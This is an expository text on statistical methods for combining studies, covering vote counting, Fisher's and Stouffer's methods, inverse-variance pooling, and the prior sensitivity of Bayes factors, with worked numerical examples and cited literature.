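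McKenzie and Brennan (2024), in *Synthesizing and presenting findings using other methods*, a chapter of a standard handbook for reviews of medical treatments, call vote counting by significance "unacceptable". They note that reviewers often do it unknowingly when they write sentences such as "3 of 10 studies showed improvement". They do accept counting how many estimates favour the treatment, regardless of significance. All four estimates in the example are above zero. If the treatment had no effect, each estimate would be equally likely to fall above or below zero, so all four would be above zero 1 time in 16, and all on the same side 1 time in 8. A two-sided test of direction with only four studies therefore can never reach 0.05. Bushman and Wang (2009), in *Vote-Counting Procedures In Meta-Analysis*, recommend relying on vote counts alone only when no study reports enough to calculate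 an effect size.

### Fisher's method

Ronald Fisher wanted to combine agricultural field trials that were each too weak to settle a decision. According to *Standard meta-analysis methods are not robust* (2021), he had in mind properly randomised experiments. His method multiplies the p-values from the trials. The product is not itself a p-value, because multiplying numbers below 1 gives a smaller number even when none of the results is significant. For example, four p-values of 0.5 multiply to about 0.06. The method therefore compares the product with the products expected by chance.

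Since p-values are spread evenly between 0 and 1 under a true null hypothesis, −2 ln p has a chi-squared distribution, a standard distribution for sums of squares, with 2 degrees of freedom. Adding up this quantity over k independent studies gives

X² = −2 × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₖ)

which has a chi-squared distribution with 2k degrees of freedom if all k null hypotheses are true. Each p-value of 0.134 in the example contributes 4.03, so X² is 16.1. With 8 degrees of freedom, a value that large has a probability of 0.041. Four results that were not significant separately are significant together.

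The studies need not be alike. Viechtbauer (2016), in *An introduction to meta-analysis*, works through three studies of a correlation with p-values of 0.02, 0.08 and 0.30, which combine to 0.018. The p-value of 0.30 makes the combined evidence slightly stronger than an average result from a study with no real effect would. Such a study adds 2 to Fisher's statistic on average, which is what a p-value of about 0.37 adds, so any smaller p-value pushes the statistic towards significance.

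The null hypothesis in Fisher's method is that the true effect is zero in every study, so rejecting it means only that at least one study has a real effect. Song and Tseng (2014), in *Hypothesis setting and order statistic for robust genomic meta-analysis*, describe a gene with a p-value of 10⁻²⁰ in one study and 0.9 in four others. Fisher's method gives a combined p-value of about 10⁻¹⁵, although four of the five studies found nothing. This result is useful to a biologist looking for genes that matter in at least one kind of tissue, but much less useful to a doctor who wants to know whether a treatment generally works. Viechtbauer calls the null "fairly uninteresting".

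Fisher's method can also mislead about direction, because a two-sided p-value does not show whether the effect was positive or negative. Suppose two of the four teams had found −0.15 instead of 0.15. All four p-values would still be 0.13 and the combined p-value would still be 0.041, but the average estimate would be zero. The treatment might help in some places and harm in others, so the result could still be correct as evidence that at least one effect is nonzero, but it would not support the treatment.

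McKenzie and Brennan therefore tell reviewers to first convert the results to one-sided p-values that all test the same direction, for instance that the treatment helps. A two-sided p-value p becomes p/2 if the estimate points in that direction and 1 − p/2 if it doesn't. The four original studies then each have a one-sided p-value of 0.067, and Fisher's method gives a combined p-value of 0.006. If two of the estimates had the opposite sign, it would give 0.20 for benefit and 0.20 for harm, neither of which is significant.

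Held, Hofmann and Pawel (2024), in *A comparison of combined p-value functions for meta-analysis*, prove that the result of the one-sided version depends on which direction the reviewer tests. In the example, testing for benefit gives 0.006. Testing for harm gives 0.9998, which looks like a p-value of 0.0002 against harm, about 30 times smaller than the p-value for benefit from the same data. This happens because small p-values dominate the product, and the studies with small p-values in the test for benefit have large ones in the test for harm.

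### Stouffer's method

Stouffer's method, which dates from a 1949 study of American soldiers, avoids this problem by adding z-values instead of logarithms. The reviewer converts each one-sided p-value back into a z-value, keeping its sign, and calculates

z = (z₁ + z₂ + … + zₖ) / √k

The formula divides by √k because the sum of k independent standard normal values has a standard deviation of √k. For the four studies, the combined z is (4 × 1.5) / 2 = 3, and the two-sided p-value is 0.003. If two of the studies had z-values of −1.5 instead, the combined z would be 0 and the p-value would be 1.

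*Powerful statistical inference for nested data using sufficient summary statistics* (2017) gives Stouffer's method the same global null as Fisher's, that no study has an effect, but the two methods differ in which departures from that null they can detect. Effects in opposite directions cancel in Stouffer's sum, so a z near zero is not evidence that every true effect is zero. A large z indicates that the effects lean one way overall, which is closer to what a reader usually wants to know. A single extreme study also influences Stouffer's result less than Fisher's. For Song and Tseng's gene with one tiny p-value, Stouffer's method gives a combined p-value of 0.03, while Fisher's gives 10⁻¹⁵.

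Neither method requires the studies to have measured the same thing. A reviewer could combine one team's t-test on a questionnaire with another team's rank test on hospital visits. McKenzie and Brennan allow this when studies report little beyond a p-value and a direction. In the University of Geneva's *Meta analysis of p-values* (2025), the statistician Ben Meuleman accepts it only as a last resort. He argues that if the effects are too different to compare, a reviewer should ask whether a single quantitative conclusion makes sense.

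### Pooling the estimates

If the studies report estimates and standard errors, a reviewer can average the estimates directly. Physicists and agricultural statisticians were already doing this in the 1930s. They gave each study a weight of 1 divided by its squared standard error, so that precise studies count for more:

pooled estimate = Σ(weight × estimate) / Σ(weight)

standard error = 1 / √Σ(weight)

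Inverse-variance pooling gives each of the four studies a weight of 1 / 0.10² = 100, so the pooled standard error is 1 / √400 = 0.05. The z and p values are the same as in Stouffer's method because the four standard errors are equal. When they differ, Stouffer's method needs suitable weights to reproduce the pooled z. Pooling also estimates the effect size, here 0.15, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.05 to 0.25.

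The null hypothesis depends on the model used to combine the studies, and *Bayesian Evidence Synthesis for the common effect model* (Nikolakopoulos, Edmar and Ntzoufras, 2021) distinguishes three. The common-effect model assumes that all the studies share one true effect, and its null is that this effect is zero. The fixed-effects model allows each study its own true effect. The paper gives the null for this model as all of these effects being zero, but the pooled z can detect a departure only if their weighted average is not zero. The random-effects model treats the true effects as draws from a distribution, and its null is that the distribution's average is zero. Testing this null requires a larger standard error when the true effects vary.

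Pooling under the common-effect model avoids the defect that Hedges and Olkin found in vote counting. The pooled standard error is always smaller than that of any single study, and *Power analysis for random-effects meta-analysis* shows that the pooled test therefore always has more power than any of the studies in it. In the example, power rises from 32% for one study to 85% for four. However, the pooled p-value is valid only if the number of studies did not depend on their results, because testing again after each new study makes a false positive more likely.

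Held and colleagues reanalysed seven trials of corticosteroids in a total of 1,703 patients hospitalised with COVID-19, and the results show how much the choice of method can matter. The pooled estimate is that steroids cut the odds of death by about a third. But only one trial, RECOVERY, was significant by itself, so a vote count would have gone six to one against the treatment. Two very small trials, with 19 and 29 patients, had estimates in the direction of harm.

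The table gives two-sided p-values from inverse-variance pooling and from five methods of combining one-sided p-values. Tippett's method uses only the smallest p-value, Edgington's uses the sum of the p-values, and the version of Wilkinson's used here uses only the largest.

| Method | Four invented studies | Seven steroid trials |
|---|---|---|
| Tippett (smallest p-value) | 0.48 | 0.002 |
| Fisher (product) | 0.011 | 0.003 |
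| Stouffer (sum of z-values, unweighted) | 0.003 | 0.04 |
| Edgington (sum of p-values) | 0.0004 | 0.18 |
| Wilkinson (largest p-value) | 0.00004 | 0.77 |
| Inverse-variance pooling | 0.003 | 0.0001 |

The order of the five p-value methods is exactly reversed between the two sets of studies. The invented studies agree perfectly but are individually weak, which favours methods that need every p-value to be fairly small. The steroid trials include one strong result and two contrary ones, which favours methods that depend mainly on the smallest p-value. No method for combining p-values is best in general. *Tables with Critical Values for the Meta-Analysis of Genuine and Fake p-Values* (2024) cites a 1954 proof by Allan Birnbaum that every reasonable method is the most powerful against some alternative. A reviewer who picks the method after seeing the p-values can therefore get almost any answer.

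Inverse-variance pooling gives the smallest p-value for the steroid trials because it weights each trial by its precision. RECOVERY, with 1,007 patients, gets about 40 times the weight of the trial with 29 patients. In an unweighted sum of p-values or z-values, the two trials count equally.

### How researchers judge four results

Van den Akker, Wicherts and colleagues (2023), in *How do psychology researchers interpret the results of multiple replication studies?*, surveyed 505 researchers in 2014 and 1,334 in 2022, most of whom had published in social and experimental psychology. Participants read that an earlier experiment had supported a theory and that four new experiments had tested it again, one with the original method and three with different methods. They were asked to assume a 50% belief in the theory before the four new results. They then saw which of the four were significant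 and moved a slider to show how strongly they now believed the theory. Each participant judged four scenarios, and the number of significant results ranged from zero to four across the survey.

In 2022 the researchers stated that each experiment had an alpha of 0.05 and a power of 0.50. Under those assumptions, a significant result multiplies the odds for the theory by 10, and a non-significant one multiplies them by 0.53. Two significant and two non-significant results together multiply the odds by about 28, which raises the theory's probability from 50% to 97%.

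| Significant results out of four | Belief by Bayes' rule | Mean stated belief, 2022 | Average of 50% and the share of significant results |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7% | 24% | 25% |
| 1 | 59% | 34% | 37.5% |
| 2 | 97% | 47% | 50% |
| 3 | 99.8% | 61% | 62.5% |
| 4 | 99.99% | 71% | 75% |

The mean beliefs in 2014 were within five percentage points of these. On average, participants behaved as if they averaged the percentage of significant results with their starting belief. They treated two significant results out of four as favoring neither side.

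Van den Akker and colleagues also compared each participant's answers with those that several strategies would produce. Only 1.6% of participants in the first survey and 2.2% in the second clearly followed Bayes' rule. The most common strategy among participants who clearly matched one was averaging the starting belief with the share of significant results, which 19% of all participants in the first survey and 22% in the second did. Nearly half did not clearly match any strategy.

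When at least one result was significant, researchers underestimated the evidence for the theory. The last sentence of the original abstract had "overestimate", which Van den Akker, Wicherts and colleagues (2025) changed in *Correction* to "underestimate", the word the data support. When no results were significant, participants overestimated the evidence, keeping a 24% belief when 7% was justified.

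The size and direction of the error depend on power. At 80% power, the correct belief after one significant result out of four would be 13%, so an answer of 34% would be too high. This complicates the first survey, which asked participants to imagine typical power for psychology, because the value they most often reported was 80%.

Some of the caution may also have been reasonable. Participants who suspected that the experimenters had steered their analyses towards significance stated lower beliefs. If such steering raised the false positive rate from 5% to 20% and left power at 50%, two significant results out of four would justify a belief of 71% instead of 97%. But four out of four would still justify 97%, and participants gave only 71%. Telling participants that the experiments were preregistered, with plans fixed in advance, made no detectable difference to their beliefs.

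### What the threshold costs

Learning only that a result was "not significant" can move a reader's belief in the wrong direction, even if the reader applies Bayes' rule perfectly, and several such results compound the error. Suppose H1 is an effect of 0.20, H0 is an effect of zero, and a reader who starts at even odds learns only that none of four studies was significant. Each study had about 52% power to detect an effect of 0.20, so each "not significant" multiplies the odds for H1 by 0.48 / 0.95, or about 0.51. Together, the four results multiply the odds by 0.067, which lowers the reader's belief in the effect from 50% to about 6%.

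The second reader sees the four estimates of 0.15. Each is 2.72 times as probable if the effect is 0.20 as it is if the effect is zero. Together they give odds of about 55 to 1, or a 98% belief, that the effect is 0.20 rather than zero.

Both readers' arithmetic is correct. The four estimates are near the top of the non-significant range, which ends at 0.196. If the true effect is 0.20, non-significant estimates average about 0.12, so 0.15 is higher than the first reader would expect even under H1.

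The example exaggerates the usual loss, because all four results fall just short of significance. Over many sets of four studies, with H0 and H1 true equally often, a reader who sees the estimates would back the wrong hypothesis about 2% of the time, compared with about 12% for a reader who sees only how many results were significant. The 12% assumes the best possible rule for that reader, which is to back H1 whenever at least one study is significant.

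A conventional meta-analysis avoids this loss without using Bayes' rule at all. If the studies share one true effect, the pooled estimate of 0.15 and its standard error of 0.05 contain everything the four estimates reveal about that effect. The likelihood ratio for any specific effect d against zero is

exp( d × (0.15 − d/2) / 0.05² )

With d = 0.20 this is exp(4), or about 55, the same as the second reader got from the separate studies. Exact p-values would also be enough if each came with its direction and standard error, because a reader could convert the p-value to z and multiply by the standard error to recover the estimate. The first reader lost information by using only whether each p-value fell below 0.05.

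## How a Bayes factor depends on the alternative hypothesis

The pooled estimate of 0.15 (standard error 0.05) favours an effect of 0.20 over zero by about 55 to 1. But H1 usually spreads its probability over many effect sizes, and the Bayes factor then depends on how wide that spread is. For these four studies, a fairly narrow spread gives 17 to 1 in favour of an effect, and a very wide one gives slightly less than 1 to 1.

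### Averaging over possible effects

The probability of the data under H1, averaged over the effect prior, is called the marginal likelihood. When the prior covers a continuous range of effect sizes, the average becomes an integral:

p(data | H1) = ∫ p(data | d) × p(d | H1) dd

H0 allows only one effect, so its marginal likelihood is just the likelihood of zero.

With a normal estimate and a normal effect prior, there is a shortcut around the integral. Suppose that under H1 the true effect has a normal distribution around zero with standard deviation τ, and that a study produces an estimate m with standard error s. The estimate is then the sum of two independent normal quantities: the true effect, with variance τ², and the chance error, with variance s². So under H1 the estimate has a normal distribution around zero with variance τ² + s². Under H0 there is only chance error, and the variance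 is s². Dividing one density by the other, and writing z for m / s, gives

BF10 = √( s² / (s² + τ²) ) × exp( (z² / 2) × τ² / (s² + τ²) )

The exponential term measures how much better H1 can fit the estimate than H0 does. It can never exceed exp(z² / 2), which is 90 for the pooled result. The square-root term penalizes H1 for spreading its weight widely, and it shrinks as τ grows, which makes the penalty larger. With τ = 0.2 the two terms are 69 and 0.243, and their product is 16.8. The table repeats the calculation for wider priors.

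| Standard deviation of the effect prior | Prior weight on effects between 0 and 0.30 | BF10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 43% | 16.8 |
| 0.5 | 23% | 8.6 |
| 1 | 12% | 4.4 |
| 5 | 2.4% | 0.9 |

The p-value is 0.003 in every row, and the middle column explains why the Bayes factors differ. The data are more probable than under H0 only if the true effect lies between 0 and 0.30, where they are on average about 38 times as probable. Effects outside that range add almost nothing to the data's average probability under H1. Each Bayes factor in the table is therefore close to 38 times the weight that H1 puts between 0 and 0.30.

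Narrowing the prior under H1 raises the Bayes factor until τ is about 0.14, where it peaks at 18.2. As τ decreases further, the Bayes factor falls towards 1, because an H1 that allows only very small effects predicts almost the same data as H0.

### Bartlett's paradox

When τ is much larger than s, the formula simplifies to

BF10 ≈ (s / τ) × exp(z² / 2)

Making the prior ten times wider therefore divides the Bayes factor by ten, whatever the data. For the pooled result, the Bayes factor falls to 1 at a τ of about 4.5 and to 0.09 at a τ of 50, which is 11 to 1 in favour of no effect. As the prior becomes flat, BF10 goes to zero however strong the data are. Bartlett raised this problem in *A comment on D. V. Lindley's statistical paradox* (1957), and it now carries his name. It affects researchers who choose a very wide prior to stay neutral about the size of the effect.

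The same formula produces Lindley's paradox, in which the sample grows, and Bartlett's paradox, in which the prior widens. *The Bayes Factor Reversal Paradox* combines sample size n and prior variance τ² into one quantity, k = nτ². When effects are measured in standard deviations of one observation, the Bayes factor depends only on z and k. For a given z, making the prior ten times wider therefore changes the Bayes factor as much as making the sample 100 times larger.

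*Bayesian hypothesis tests with diffuse priors* (2017) treats Bartlett's paradox as a practical problem, because very wide priors can lead to tests with extremely small power. In the four-study example, if the true effect is 0.15, a pooled estimate with a standard error of 0.05 gives a Bayes factor above 3 about 75% of the time when τ is 0.2, but only 35% of the time when τ is 5. To avoid this, the paper proposes "cake priors", which become vague at linked rates under both hypotheses, so that the terms that would otherwise go to infinity cancel.

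A Bayes factor can also favour H0 over H1 when the data support a specific nonzero effect over H0. At τ = 50 the pooled data favour H0 over H1 by 11 to 1, yet they favour an effect of exactly 0.15 over H0 by 90 to 1. Both H0 and the vague H1 predicted the data badly, and H1 did worse. Smithson (2019), in *Can Bayes Factors "Prove" the Null Hypothesis?*, warns that this combination becomes more probable as samples grow, so reporting only the comparison with a vague alternative can mislead readers about the null.

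### Default priors

Researchers who don't want to devise an effect prior for each study can use a conventional one. In psychology this is usually a Cauchy distribution, which resembles a normal distribution with much heavier tails. Its scale sets its width, with half of the weight lying within that distance of zero. Jeffreys used a scale of 1, in standard deviations of the outcome. According to *Bayes factors for superiority, non-inferiority, and equivalence designs*, his reasons were largely practical. With a Cauchy prior, the Bayes factor is exactly 1 when the data are completely uninformative and grows without limit when the data are overwhelming. He had no philosophical objection to more informed priors.

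A widely used R package has a narrower default scale of 0.707. For the pooled result, the Bayes factor is 3.5 with a scale of 1 and 4.8 with a scale of 0.707.

Replication Index's *Wagenmakers’ Default Prior is Inconsistent with the Observed Results in Psychologial Research* (2016), a critical blog post, points out that a scale of 1 puts half the prior's weight on effects larger than one standard deviation. Most effects that psychologists observe are smaller than that. Chance error pushes estimates up as well as down, so most true effects cannot be larger than one standard deviation. The narrower default reduces the mismatch but still puts 39% of its weight on effects that large.

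The other common default is the unit-information prior, which is behind Jeffreys's approximation. Aust and colleagues describe two versions. One is centred on the null value, which for the pooled result is the normal prior with τ = 1, and gives 4.4. The other is centred on the estimate itself and gives 4.5. The second version is not strictly a prior, because it uses the data to choose its centre, but it is mathematically convenient and justifies the Bayesian information criterion, a popular formula for comparing models.

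A prior containing one observation's worth of information can be odd. In a test of whether a coin is fair, such a prior centred on fairness gives 41% of its weight to coins that land on the same side more than nine times out of ten.

*Prior sensitivity of null hypothesis Bayesian testing* (Hoijtink, 2022) instead proposes choosing the width of the prior so that the Bayes factor is 19 to 1 in favour of H0 when the observed effect is exactly zero. With even prior odds, H0 then has a 95% probability. For a normal prior, this rule makes τ about 19 times the standard error, which is 1.9 for each of the four studies but 0.95 for the pooled result, although the treatment is the same. The rule makes the test behave consistently when the observed effect is zero, but H1 no longer describes what anyone expects of the treatment.

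### Informed priors

The argument for an informed prior is that H1 should match what the researcher's theory predicts. If the teams tested the treatment because they expected a small benefit, H1 can exclude harmful effects. Restricting the normal prior with τ = 0.2 to positive effects raises the Bayes factor from 16.8 to 33. A team that expected an effect of about 0.2 and used a prior standard deviation of 0.1 would get 36.

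An informed prior can also produce a Bayes factor that favours no effect over H1. A team that expected an effect of 0.5, with the same uncertainty, would get a Bayes factor of 0.30, which is more than 3 to 1 in favour of no effect. The treatment probably works, but its effect does not match what this team's theory predicted.

Researchers can build a prior from experts' expectations, but experts differ. *Expert agreement in prior elicitation and its effects on Bayesian inference* compared the Bayes factors that different experts' priors produced across two databases of published studies. No expert's prior gave consistently higher or lower Bayes factors than another's, so a reader cannot correct for an expert's optimism with a fixed adjustment.

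For this reason many statisticians recommend a sensitivity analysis, which repeats the calculation over a range of priors. A worked example in *Diagnosing the Misuse of the Bayes Factor in Applied Research* (Tendeiro, Kiers and colleagues, 2024) compares 110 American undergraduates with 104 Western adults on a questionnaire about vulnerability to depression. The groups differed by about 0.15 standard deviations, with p = 0.27. The default Cauchy prior gives a Bayes factor of 3.7 in favour of no difference. Tendeiro and colleagues acknowledge that they know little about the topic and that an expert might think differences above 0.1 or 0.3 quite unlikely. With a normal prior whose standard deviation is 0.1, the Bayes factor is 1.0, which favours neither hypothesis.

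*Efficient Bayes Factor Sensitivity Analysis via Posterior Density Ratios* (2026) avoids repeating the calculation for each prior width. It treats the prior's scale as another unknown in one larger model and recovers the whole curve of Bayes factors from that model. In its t-test example, the data favour H0 at every width. For the four studies, the curve runs from 18 to below 1, so the reader still has to decide which widths are relevant.

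### Two readers, two Bayes factors

Dienes (2016) states as a principle that the data should change everyone's belief by the same amount, and this is the main attraction of published Bayes factors. Critics object that the Bayes factor depends on the effect prior, and that readers who agree a treatment might work can reasonably disagree about how large its effect would be. They conclude that the same data should change these readers' odds by different amounts, so no single published Bayes factor can be right for all of them.

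A dispute over extrasensory perception followed this pattern. The psychologist Daryl Bem published experiments that he took as evidence for it. Eric-Jan Wagenmakers and three colleagues reanalysed them with a default prior for the effect size and found no convincing support. Bem, Utts and Johnson replied that the default was unrealistic and that the same data gave strong evidence under a more reasonable prior. The two sides disagreed about how large the effect would be if it existed. Either Bayes factor would still have to be combined with the prior odds that the effect exists, which a sceptic could set extremely low.

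Defenders of the Bayes factor accept the first two steps but deny that they reveal a defect. *The Misconception* (Bayesian Spectacles) argues that researchers should judge hypotheses by their predictions, and that predictions have to come from the prior. An H1 that predicts effects around 0.5 is a different hypothesis from one that predicts effects around 0.2, so the two should have different Bayes factors.

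The blog post contrasts this with Murray Aitkin's 1991 proposal to average the likelihood over the posterior distribution instead of the prior. Aitkin's version removes the sensitivity to τ, so the pooled result gives 64 whether τ is 0.2 or 5. But it uses the data twice, once to adjust H1 and once to test it. With a wide prior, it can never favour H0 by more than 1.4 to 1, even if the estimate is exactly zero.

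The defence is sound, but it limits Dienes's principle to readers who accept the same H1. Other readers need either the Bayes factor for each possible effect size or the estimate and its standard error, so that they can average over their own prior.

### Is an effect ever exactly zero?

Andrew Gelman and other statisticians object to H0 itself. They argue that in psychology and medicine, almost every treatment or difference between groups has some effect, however small. Someone who believes this gives H0 a probability of zero, which no Bayes factor can change.

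Tendeiro and Kiers (2022), in *With Bayesian estimation one can get all that Bayes factors offer*, accept that theory can make an effect of exactly zero credible for extrasensory perception, but consider such cases rare in the study of behaviour. In other cases, they think zero stands in for a negligible effect.

The four studies support Sellke and colleagues' warning that a point null can stand in for a range of negligible effects only when those effects are small relative to the standard error. If H0 covers effects between −0.01 and 0.01, and H1 covers the rest of the normal prior with τ = 0.2, the pooled Bayes factor is 16.5, almost the same as before. If H0 covers effects from −0.05 to 0.05, the Bayes factor falls to about 8. The critics' point therefore matters mainly for large studies.

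A more radical reply is that neither hypothesis has to be true. Van Ravenzwaaij and Wagenmakers (2022), in *Advantages Masquerading as “Issues” in Bayesian Hypothesis Testing*, argue that a Bayes factor compares predictions, and that refusing to use false models would rule out all inference because every statistical model is false. This argument supports using the Bayes factor to compare how well two hypotheses predict the data. It gives less support for multiplying prior odds by the Bayes factor, because those odds concern whether a hypothesis is true.

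### Narrow and broad hypotheses

If one hypothesis implies another, evidence should support the broader one at least as much as the narrower one. For example, anyone convinced that an effect is exactly zero must also be convinced that it is not above zero. Schervish (1996), in *P Values*, calls a measure of support coherent if it meets this condition, and shows that p-values do not meet it.

The four studies give a two-sided p-value of 0.0027 for an effect of exactly zero. The one-sided p-value for an effect of zero or less is half that, even though this hypothesis is broader. Schervish mentions an American discrimination case in which the plaintiff's statistician had to explain to a judge why the right p-value was the one-sided 0.037 rather than the two-sided 0.074.

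The same thing happens when both hypotheses are intervals. Schervish takes an observation of 2.18 with a standard error of 1. The p-value for the hypothesis that the true value lies between −0.5 and 0.5 is 0.0502, and for the wider interval from −0.82 to 0.52 it is 0.0498. A researcher who tests both at the 0.05 level rejects the wider interval but not the narrower one inside it.

Schervish finds no repair that satisfies him. One option is to give each hypothesis the p-value of its best-fitting member. This is coherent, but every interval that contains the estimate scores 1, so the measure cannot distinguish between them. Another is to read the p-value as a score that penalises hypotheses for including values far from the data, but this fails for some distributions.

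Lavine and Schervish (1999) found that Bayes factors have the same flaw. Suppose the treatment in the running example either causes a harm of 0.30, has no effect, or gives a benefit of 0.30. If a single study estimates an effect of 0.15 with a standard error of 0.10, that estimate is equally probable under no effect and under the benefit, and almost impossible under the harm.

| True effect | Prior probability | Relative probability of the estimate | Posterior probability |
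|---|---|---|---|
| −0.30 | 1/4 | 0.0001 | almost 0 |
| 0 | 1/4 | 1 | 1/3 |
| 0.30 | 1/2 | 1 | 2/3 |

Testing "no effect" against the other two possibilities requires averaging the probability of the estimate over harm and benefit. Benefit has twice the prior weight of harm, so the average is 2/3, compared with 1 under "no effect", and the Bayes factor in favour of "no effect" is 1.5. The hypothesis "no benefit" covers both harm and no effect. The average probability of the estimate under "no benefit" is 1/2, compared with 1 under benefit, so the Bayes factor in favour of "no benefit" is 0.5. The same estimate therefore supports "no effect" but counts against "no benefit", even though "no effect" implies "no benefit".

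The posterior probabilities are consistent. "No effect" has risen from 1/4 to 1/3, and "no benefit" has fallen from 1/2 to 1/3, because the data have nearly ruled out harm. A Bayes factor measures the change in belief, and a broad hypothesis can lose probability while one of its parts gains it. The prior probabilities and likelihoods here follow an example from an online journal club at CTSpedia, where the statistician Peter Bacchetti concluded that Schervish's condition was at fault. That seems right for a reader who uses the Bayes factor to update prior odds, since both calculations end at 1/3. Violating the condition is a serious flaw only for someone who reads a Bayes factor as the total support for a hypothesis.

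### Eleven issues and an answer

*A Review of Issues About Null Hypothesis Bayesian Testing* (Tendeiro and Kiers, 2019) lists eleven problems with Bayes factors that test an exact null. Some are problems with the method: Bayes factors can be hard to compute, depend on the prior for the effect, often rely on defaults, and can disagree with estimates of the effect. They can favour the null in some circumstances and the alternative in others, and they often agree with p-values. Other problems are mistakes researchers make, such as treating a Bayes factor as the probability of a hypothesis, concluding that the better-supported hypothesis is probably true, or relying on verbal labels for the size of a Bayes factor.

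Tendeiro and colleagues found signs of such misconceptions in a review of 167 psychology articles that used Bayes factors. The earlier 2019 review recommends more emphasis on posterior probabilities because they directly answer researchers' most common questions.

Van Ravenzwaaij and Wagenmakers agreed with many of the recommendations but argued that several of the issues are advantages. In their view, sensitivity to the prior, for example, follows from judging hypotheses by their predictions. They recommended sensitivity analyses and defended default priors as an efficient way to communicate evidence, and one that many researchers would consider less open to bias. They wrote that a default Bayes factor, "however blindly applied", is usually better than none.

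Tendeiro (2021), in the slides *Different perspectives on the Bayes factor*, objects that these positions are inconsistent, because sensitivity to the prior cannot be ideal, a reason for care and something researchers may ignore all at once. The four studies support Tendeiro's objection to ignoring it. If each team blindly applies the default Cauchy prior, each reports a Bayes factor of about 3 to 1 in favour of no effect, but a reviewer who applies the same prior to the pooled estimate gets 4.8 to 1 in favour of an effect.

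The two sides also disagree about what "evidence for the null" means. Tendeiro and Kiers insist that it is always relative to a particular H1, so researchers should not present it as evidence for H0 in general. Their opponents' account of prediction does not contradict this. The example from Smithson's warning, with 11 to 1 for H0 and 90 to 1 against it, shows why any report should include this qualification.

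### Estimating instead of testing

Gelman, commenting on a post at Data Colada, a blog about research methods, said that a person can do Bayesian inference for a lifetime without computing a Bayes factor. One can instead start with a prior distribution for the effect size, update it with each study, and report the result, without giving any hypothesis special status.

Sosa, Martínez and Cruz-Reyes (2025) derive the rule for updating normal distributions in *The Bayesian Way*. The posterior's precision (1 divided by the variance) is the prior's precision plus the study's. The posterior mean is the average of the prior mean and the study's estimate, weighted by their precisions. The posterior after one study then becomes the prior for the next.

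Suppose a reader starts with a normal prior with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.2, which gives it a precision of 25. Each study has a precision of 100. After the first study, the posterior mean is (25 × 0 + 100 × 0.15) / 125, or 0.12.

| Studies seen | Posterior mean | 95% interval | Chance that the treatment does harm | Chance that the effect exceeds 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −0.39 to 0.39 | 50% | 31% |
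| 1 | 0.12 | −0.06 to 0.30 | 9% | 59% |
| 2 | 0.133 | 0.00 to 0.26 | 2.3% | 69% |
| 3 | 0.138 | 0.03 to 0.25 | 0.6% | 76% |
| 4 | 0.141 | 0.05 to 0.24 | 0.2% | 80% |

The last row would be the same if the studies came in a different order or if we updated once with the pooled estimate. The intervals are 95% credible intervals, meaning that, given the prior, the effect has a 95% probability of lying inside. *Bayesian inference for psychology. Part I* contrasts them with confidence intervals, where 95% is how often the procedure would produce an interval containing the true effect if researchers used it repeatedly.

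A vague prior affects estimates far less than it affects the Bayes factor. Raising the prior's standard deviation from 0.2 to 5 moves the final posterior mean from 0.141 to 0.150 and the chance that the effect exceeds 0.10 from 80% to 84%, but it lowers the Bayes factor from 16.8 to 0.9.

Software can report strong evidence for a zero effect alongside a credible interval that excludes zero. This happens because the interval is calculated assuming that H1 is true, while the Bayes factor also depends on how poorly a vague H1 predicted the data.

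Van Ravenzwaaij and Wagenmakers object that estimation assumes the null hypothesis to be false, when its truth is often "the very target of inference". A smooth prior does assign zero probability to an effect of exactly zero, before and after the data. Tendeiro and Kiers answer with a spike-and-slab prior, which puts a lump of probability on zero and spreads the rest over other values. With half the prior probability on the spike and a slab of standard deviation 0.2, the pooled result leaves a 5.6% chance of no effect, equivalent to the Bayes factor of 16.8. With a slab of standard deviation 5, the chance is 53%, so Bartlett's paradox also affects estimation when the prior includes a spike.

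Tendeiro and Kiers would rather replace the spike with a narrow block of probability over negligible effects, and then with a smooth peak, partly because drawing the block shows how strong an assumption the spike is. If half the prior probability lies within 0.001 of zero, the density at 0.001 is roughly 1,000 times the density at 0.0011. Someone testing extrasensory perception might defend such a prior. But someone deciding whether to offer the treatment mainly needs to know whether its benefit is large enough to be worth the cost, and the last column of the table shows that without a spike.

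## When Bayes factors can be multiplied

Readers who estimate an effect reach the same posterior distribution whether they update on the four studies one at a time or all at once. Multiplying the studies' Bayes factors gives the same result as analysing the pooled data only if each later Bayes factor takes the earlier results into account, and published Bayes factors usually don't. If four teams each test a fairly wide H1, the product of their Bayes factors can favour no effect by 9 to 1 when the pooled data favour an effect by almost the same odds.

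### One exact effect size

Multiplication is exact when each hypothesis is a single effect size. When an effect of 0.20 is compared with zero, the four likelihood ratios of 2.72 multiply to about 55, the same as the ratio for the pooled estimate.

The two agree because each hypothesis specifies an exact effect. If the true effect is 0.20, each team's estimate is 0.20 plus that team's own chance error, so one team's estimate does not help predict another's. The probability of all four results under H1 is therefore the product of their individual probabilities, and the same holds under H0. Dividing the first product by the second gives the product of the four likelihood ratios. The studies can differ in size and results, and their order does not matter.

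The studies have to be independent. If two of the four papers described the same patients, multiplying their likelihood ratios would count those patients twice, as would pooling the papers as if they were separate studies.

### A range of effect sizes

Multiplying the studies' Bayes factors gives the wrong combined Bayes factor when H1 allows more than one effect size and all the studies share one true effect. In the simplest case, H1 gives half its weight to an effect of 0.15 and half to an effect of 0.40. Each study then has a Bayes factor of 1.6, and multiplying four of them gives 6.7.

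But if the four studies share one effect, that effect is either 0.15 or 0.40. The four estimates together are 90 times as probable under an effect of 0.15 as under H0, and about 0.0003 times as probable under an effect of 0.40. The average of these two ratios is 45, so the correct Bayes factor is almost seven times the product.

The product is too low because it averages over effect sizes separately in each study, as if the treatment could have an effect of 0.15 for the first team and 0.40 for the second. There are 16 combinations of effects across the four studies, and only one has an effect of 0.15 in all of them.

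The error grows with the spread of the effect prior:

| Effect under H1 | One study | Product of four | Four studies pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly 0.20 | 2.72 | 55 | 55 |
| Normal around 0.20, standard deviation 0.02 | 2.68 | 51 | 54 |
| Normal around 0.20, standard deviation 0.10 | 2.05 | 18 | 36 |
| Normal around zero, standard deviation 0.5 | 0.58 | 0.11 | 8.6 |
| Default Cauchy around zero, scale 0.707 | 0.33 | 0.012 | 4.8 |

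Multiplying does little harm when the prior is much narrower than the standard error. But with a prior standard deviation of 0.5, each study slightly favours no effect, and the product across four studies is nearly 9 to 1 against an effect. The problem gets worse with more studies. For ten studies with the same result, the product would be about 240 to 1 against an effect, while the pooled data would favour an effect by more than 4,000 to 1.

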